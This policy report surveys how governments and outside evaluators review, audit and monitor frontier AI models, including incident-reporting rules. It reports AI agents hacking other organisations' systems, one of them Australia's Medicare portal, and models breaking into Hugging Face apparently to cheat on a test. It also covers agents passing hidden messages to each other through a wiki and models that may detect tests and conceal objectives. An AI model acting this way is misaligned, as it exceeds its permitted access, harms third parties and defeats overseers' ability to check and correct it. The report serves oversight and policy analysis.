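Officials finished the framework around 1 August and decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting on it agreed to the arrangement. The best public account of its contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings. They described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are excluded. During the government's review, the model must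 stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company must limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, not early versions.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government refused at the end of October, despite an agreement with the group the month before (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework and 28 records, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted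 partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Those 28 records run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for more than a month before the framework existed. For the legal basis, the government pointed only to a draft executive order from May.

### The export-control order

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used a different power to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

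According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers.

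The reported trigger was a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, giving access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic held that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for its technical evaluations, legal authority and criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

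On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order's restrictions on Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as DW reported, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Commerce relied on both its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about goods that might reach military or intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it authority over such access was still before Congress. The rule on military and intelligence users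 applies to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standard a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. The order against Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they did not cooperate. The complaint does not come only from the president's political opponents, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by 26 June.

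The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which acted much as it would under a licensing law even though no one had issued a legal order against it. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. The company then waited until the administration gave it the "green light" for a broad release, which Axios reported on 8 July, according to Conner. OpenAI made clear that it did not want this process to become the long-term default (RANE, 2026).

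The simplest of several replies is that the executive order rules out licensing, but that disclaimer covers only the section of the order that set up the framework, and it did not stop Commerce from using export law. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* originally described the order as a victory for those who want AI to develop quickly, but that was before the action against Anthropic.

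The framework's scope is a better reason not to call it a licensing system, which would be unlikely to exempt so many capable models. Developers don't have to submit their models, and the framework covers only closed models, not open ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a policy consultant says the framework was never the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

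The administration also defends the export order itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order responded to a national security concern. He presented it as a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). On that account, the June order was an emergency measure, and the framework is the orderly process that replaced it. This defence would be more convincing if outsiders could read the standards. Kessler also acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed the order before Commerce sent it, but maintained that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

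The events of June showed that the federal government can delay or reverse a release by a leading American developer without a new statute, although this power is narrower than a licensing system. The legal weakness of the export order may not matter much, since a lawsuit can easily take longer than the commercial life of a model. It is much less clear whether officials have kept using this leverage since August. There is no public record of a refusal under the framework, but the framework and the emails are both secret, so one could have happened without anyone outside knowing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that even the range of models the framework covered was still unknown.

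Calling this a licence may be too generous, because a company that receives a private request from the White House cannot read the criteria or appeal against a refusal, as a licence applicant normally can. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rules. Conner objects to the lack of published rules and a clear route to court. Conner accepts the government having a power to restrict dangerous models, and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

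### Voluntary testing in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests frontier models before and after release. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. It shares its findings with the developers, and the public sees only what the institute or the developer decides to publish.

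The institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Companies released such systems anyway, which shows the limits of advice. But developers do act on some findings. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests that defeated its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of those safeguards in response. A test with no legal force can still make a model safer if the developer wants to know the answer and has time to fix the problem, but it is least useful when the developer is determined to launch.

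The table gives the position in December 2026. It puts the assessments that can block a release first.

| Effect on release | Assessment | What it covers | Who assesses | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can block | China's filing for public generative AI services | Mainly content and training data | The company, then regulators | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Can block | EU conformity assessment with a notified body (some biometric systems and regulated products) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Notified body | Notified body |
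| Can block, on doubtful legal grounds | US export-control letter | National security risks, without published criteria | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding a licence |
| Informs, with government pressure behind it | Framework under the June 2026 executive order | Mainly cyber capabilities | NSA and other agencies | Nobody in law |
| Only informs | EU conformity assessment by the provider (most listed high-risk uses) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider | Only the provider |
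| Only informs | Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Systemic risks | The provider, sometimes with outside evaluators | Only the provider |
| Only informs | California's law, and those of New York and Illinois once in force | Catastrophic risks | The developer | Only the developer |
| Only informs | CAISI agreements | National security capabilities | CAISI and other agencies | Only the developer |
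| Only informs | UK AI Security Institute testing | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The institute | Only the developer |

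## Who checks that a company's account is true?

For most of the assessments that laws require, the developer picks the tests, runs them and reports the results, and it loses money if those results delay a launch. The American state laws forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban only helps if someone outside the company can discover that a statement is false.

An honest company can also be wrong about its own models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August while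 gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Preparing for this outside check led the company to correct its account before METR had found anything.

Apart from government testers and the EU's notified bodies, five kinds of check are in use or about to start.

| Check | Access it needs | What it can detect | Who pays | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Internal records and staff interviews | Departures from the law or the company's own framework | The company | Illinois, from 2028 |
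| Outside model evaluation | The model, preferably without its safeguards | Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | The company or the evaluator | No, but the Code of Practice asks signatories for it, with exceptions |
| Embedded assessment | Much the same access as an employee | Faults in internal monitoring and security | So far, largely the evaluator | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Policies, procedures and records | Gaps in how the company manages AI | The company | No |
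| Disclosure by an employee | Whatever the employee's job provides | Concealment and broken promises | The employee, if the employer retaliates | No, but California, Illinois and the EU protect it |

### Audits required by law

Legislators have found it hard to keep outside audits in a bill. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required them every year. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, delayed the first audit until 2030, and the final law requires none. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but the enacted version does not. In California, a large developer only has to explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none could comply by saying so.

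*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that SB 53 kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. SB 53 did drop the outside checks, but it does have civil penalties, which the paper wrongly lists as dropped.

Illinois kept its yearly audit requirement for large developers. Amendments addressed objections from Republican senators, Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither party may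 have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general also gets the redacted copy and can request access to the report, but with the same redactions. A court could presumably order the company to hand over the redacted parts, but the attorney general would first need grounds to sue.

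The audit also tests compliance rather than safety. If a company's framework promised a single weak test for hacking skills, and the company ran it, the auditor would have to report that the company had kept its promise. The auditor can do more about false statements, because the ban on misleading claims is in the same section of the law as the framework requirement and so falls within the audit. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has little equivalent, so the first auditors will have much freedom to decide what a proper audit is.

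The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they search early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and find no one suitable. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

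The second exception could become important, because few organisations are qualified to do this work. A company that offered evaluators little time or poor access might get no suitable applicants. The AI Office can question the company's explanation, but the code gives it no role in choosing the evaluator.

### Proposals for deeper checks

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. The paper is about compliance reviews. A reviewer could work directly from the framework's wording, but a more rigorous option is to turn it into a list of controls to check. For example, a promise to test every model before launch would become a requirement for a test report dated before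 the launch.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviews that vary widely in thoroughness. In the least thorough, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and inspect the company's systems every year, the public gets a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company could call either one an independent review. Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews cost money, take up staff time and could leak secrets, but point out that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior managers.

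A larger scheme comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without ever being released. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
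- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The levels would help readers of an audit, who often can't tell how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since a company can change a model within days of an audit. To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, they propose standard contracts, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a supervisory body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They have no settled answer to the problem of companies paying their own auditors, and call for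 urgent work on alternatives. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from a bigger market for audits, though that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

Advocates of auditing argue that publication is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details secret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing loss-of-control risks. A financial auditor applies agreed rules to a standard set of accounts, but nobody has agreed how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor's conclusion is therefore largely a private judgement, and Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. The two positions are compatible for most subjects, but they conflict when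 the most informative evidence is also the most secret.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes putting evaluators inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to what its own risk assessors have. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site. Most AI evaluators have tested models remotely, which reveals little about how a developer supervises the AI agents that write its code and run its experiments.

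Two trials had taken place by then. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure. In the summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

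Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. No law requires the companies to do this, so either could end the arrangement.

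### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much difference access makes. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also gave METR the internal version, which contains material cut from the public one.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, was based entirely on the internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods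 would have detected a higher risk.

Examples withheld from the public report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who had read only that report would have been too reassured. Readers could learn that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it, but not what those ways were. Anthropic withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and AI training data, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), which calls this reasonable but a gap in transparency.

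Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic was less forthcoming about a second investigation into how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR had far more access this time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no fee, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

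In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

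The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic reported that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty.

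In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December to supply the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Parliament therefore has to trust METR much as it would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic.

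Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. It has still repeatedly published criticism of a company it depends on for access, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it. But METR remains in a weak position because it can lose that access at any time.

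Some of the terms have since improved. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

### Can tests of behaviour prove that a model is safe?

Better access would not solve every problem, because most evaluators judge a model by what it does in tests. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests cannot support some of the claims that governance frameworks now call for, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective could recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Its results would then be the same as those of a model without one, so evaluators could not use them to tell which kind of model they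 had.

They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and can measure bias or how well the model handles unusual inputs. They object only to using good behaviour in those tests as proof that something is absent.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if models can recognise tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and that the tests expose 80% of such models and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. If models usually recognise the tests, so that only 10% of models with hidden objectives are exposed, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Evaluators rarely know which of these situations they are in.

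Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One method, the linear probe, is a simple statistical tool that finds patterns in a model's internal activity associated with behavior such as deception. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators seldom have the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are not mature enough to close the gap on their own.

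But the laws don't require proof. Illinois, for instance, will require a developer to describe how it assesses and manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but not to show that the model never would. A regulator that wants to keep risk low can combine several kinds of imperfect evidence, including tests, monitoring, experience in use and limits on what a model can do. METR (2026) relied partly on experience in use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

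This reply is sound for now, but it will get weaker as models improve. METR's October conclusion depended mainly on the models' limited capabilities. For a more capable model, the conclusion would depend more on tests that the model might recognise. METR had already warned, in the review of Opus 4.6, that awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's results. Regulators can reasonably accept behavioural tests as evidence about risk, but they should not accept a claim that a model has no hidden objectives when that claim is based on the model passing those tests.

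### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can get an outside endorsement more easily through ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate applies to a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the company has a procedure for assessing risks, keeps records of using it, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. The company decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also selects controls from a list in the standard and has to justify any it leaves out.

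The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and doesn't require auditors to test one. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, a year before the incident that its first search missed. The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake, because their job was to examine how the company managed AI, not what its models would do in a misconfigured test. A certificate is poor evidence about whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack, but it gives a hospital choosing between software suppliers useful evidence that someone at the supplier is responsible for AI risks and keeps records.

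### Protection for employees who speak up

Auditors see what a company shows them or what they know to ask for, so employees may know about things the auditors miss. Employees also have more to lose by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report that a developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

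SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the billing system who found a concealed test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee and exempts those employees' reports from freedom of information requests. Its law also sets up confidential reporting channels, according to StateScoop.

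New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower protection during drafting. The state's general labour law still protects employees who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many contractors, so in some respects it is broader than California's AI statute. But it does not require AI developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

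The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model provider can use it to send evidence anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them further questions without learning who they are. Until the directive covered the AI Act, anonymity was the main safeguard for anyone reporting a breach of that act alone.

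Anonymity may still protect many of the people with the most to report better than European law does. Much of the leading American developers' staff works in California, and an employee dismissed in San Francisco would struggle to enforce a European right against retaliation. SB 53 may not help either, because it protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities but does not mention foreign regulators.

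## What must be monitored and reported after release?

Some faults appear only after release, when far more people use a system than tested it. Frameworks deal with such faults through three duties: monitoring, reporting and correction. Summaries of the law often merge these duties, though a company can fulfil any one and neglect the others. Suppose the AI software that runs a city's traffic lights starts to give pedestrians too little time to cross. Monitoring means collecting the data that would reveal the problem, reporting means telling an authority when a car hits someone, and correction means changing the timing or switching the software off.

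### Monitoring

For high-risk systems such as the traffic software, the AI Act requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. The city, as deployer, must monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months and warn the provider of any danger. These duties will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

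Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents, and the Code of Practice supplies a method. Under the relevant part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories gather information about their models' capabilities and effects, which can come from sources such as user feedback and public forums. They must also check police reports, the news and social media for incidents. They must give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Signatories can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

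California's SB 53 does not separately require developers to monitor how people use their models. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the developer decides how closely to monitor for them. New York and Illinois take the same approach.

China's generative AI rules require providers to run a complaints channel and to act when they find illegal output or a customer using the service to break the law. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to set up a system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and to tell the science ministry how they have done so. The voluntary frameworks are more general. NIST's framework, for instance, recommends a plan for monitoring systems after deployment but leaves its contents to the organisation.

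### Reporting

Reporting has the most precise rules of the three. The table gives the main deadlines as of December 2026.

| Framework | What counts as an incident | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Company learns its model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
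| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days | Company learns its model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Company learns its model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Company learns its model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
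| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | Provider or deployer learns of the incident | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death of a person | 10 days | Provider or deployer learns of the incident | National market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Provider or deployer learns of the incident | National market surveillance authority |
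| California SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Any of these, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
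| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Developer learns of the incident | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Larger network incidents, such as a leak of data on more than a million people | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Network operator discovers the incident | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police |

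An Illinois law that closely follows California's will also require incident reports, but it has not yet taken effect. South Korea's act, the Seoul commitments and the NIST framework set no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose the provider of the traffic software learns on 3 March that a pedestrian has died, and works out on 20 March that its software was probably a cause. On a plain reading of the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is due by 13 March, ten days after the provider learned of the death. If the ten days started when the provider identified its software as a probable cause, following the Code of Practice's approach, the report would be due by 30 March. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first, which makes the earlier deadline easier to meet. According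 to the law firm Freshfields, the city must take over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider within 24 hours.

SB 53 as enacted counts its 15-day reporting deadline from the discovery of an incident, which can come months after the incident itself, although a California State Assembly analysis counted it from the incident. A company that never looks for incidents may therefore never have to report one. The European and American deadlines all share this weakness to some degree, so their effectiveness depends on the monitoring duties, which are much vaguer.

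The laws also differ on what a report must contain. A first report under the code covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then has 60 days to send a final report with an analysis of the causes. The Commission published a template in November 2025 (MLex, 2025). California requires much less. CounselStack's copy of the relevant section lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use.

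Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, mostly go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts them as incidents. The code mentions near misses only as background information in a report on an actual incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (Institute for Law & AI) points out that SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state about a substantial danger that has not yet led to an incident. Regulators may therefore miss warnings that come before any harm.

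### Correcting the fault

Under Article 73, a provider that reports an incident must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes without first telling the authorities. In the traffic example, the provider could not quietly retrain the software and leave investigators with a version that no longer had the fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the incident report.

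For AI in medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries.

For general-purpose models, the code ties corrective action to the company's own risk thresholds. If an incident shows that a risk is no longer acceptable, the company must repeat the steps required before release and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An incident counts as resolved only when the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and dealt with the related systemic risks. The company first judges whether the risk is acceptable and whether the incident is resolved, but the AI Office can challenge both judgements.

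Withdrawal has a practical weakness as a remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, observed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a provider can claim to have shut down the model at fault and moved to another. Pandit would rather regulators explain what they could require to prevent a repeat, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

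SB 53 does not directly require a developer to correct anything after an incident. The developer must do whatever it committed to in its framework, and its report to the state need not include a plan to fix the problem. China's rules on generative AI are more direct but narrower. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities.

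### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

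*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

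The Code of Practice is the only one of these frameworks that might have required a report. OpenAI has signed it, and a break-in at a government agency appears to fall under the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. If OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 12 August, its first report was due at the AI Office by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The deadline would have been earlier if OpenAI had known sooner.

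OpenAI could dispute this in several ways. The code does not define how grave a breach must be to count as serious, so the company could argue that reading some program files is not serious enough. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a provider that had not signed the code would have a stronger case. The code does not limit reports to incidents in Europe, but the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, and this harm was in Australia. It is also unclear whether the duty to report covers unreleased models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the agent as a research model, which leaves open whether it was a version of a product already on sale.

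Article 73 would not have applied, since the portal was outside the EU and the agent was not a high-risk system on the European market. SB 53 was in force, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. The breach could have been reportable under SB 53 only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, and nothing in the public record suggests it did. If it had been reportable, the report would have been due to California's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on 15 August, but the act does not take effect until January.

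Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, although the government plans to introduce one in 2027. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information they hold. No personal information seems to have leaked in this case. Even if it had, the duty to report would have fallen on the victim, Services Australia, which could not report a breach it had not noticed. China's cybersecurity rules have the same limitation, because they mainly rely on the operator of the affected network to report.

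None of the European or American duties in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model, so even a prompt report to regulators in Brussels would not necessarily have helped Services Australia. NIST's voluntary framework does recommend telling affected communities about incidents. A legal duty to notify the victim would have addressed the Australian complaint more directly than a shorter deadline for reporting to a foreign regulator.

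### Other incidents in 2026

The harm from the July intrusion into Hugging Face is easier to classify, because the code's five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that broke into the company's production systems were apparently trying to cheat on the test they were taking. It is unclear whether European law covers that test.

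OpenAI publicly confirmed that break-in within days. It was much slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this only on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. The company had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and the wiki as a case of misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Security incidents have well-established procedures, but OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2026) that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment".

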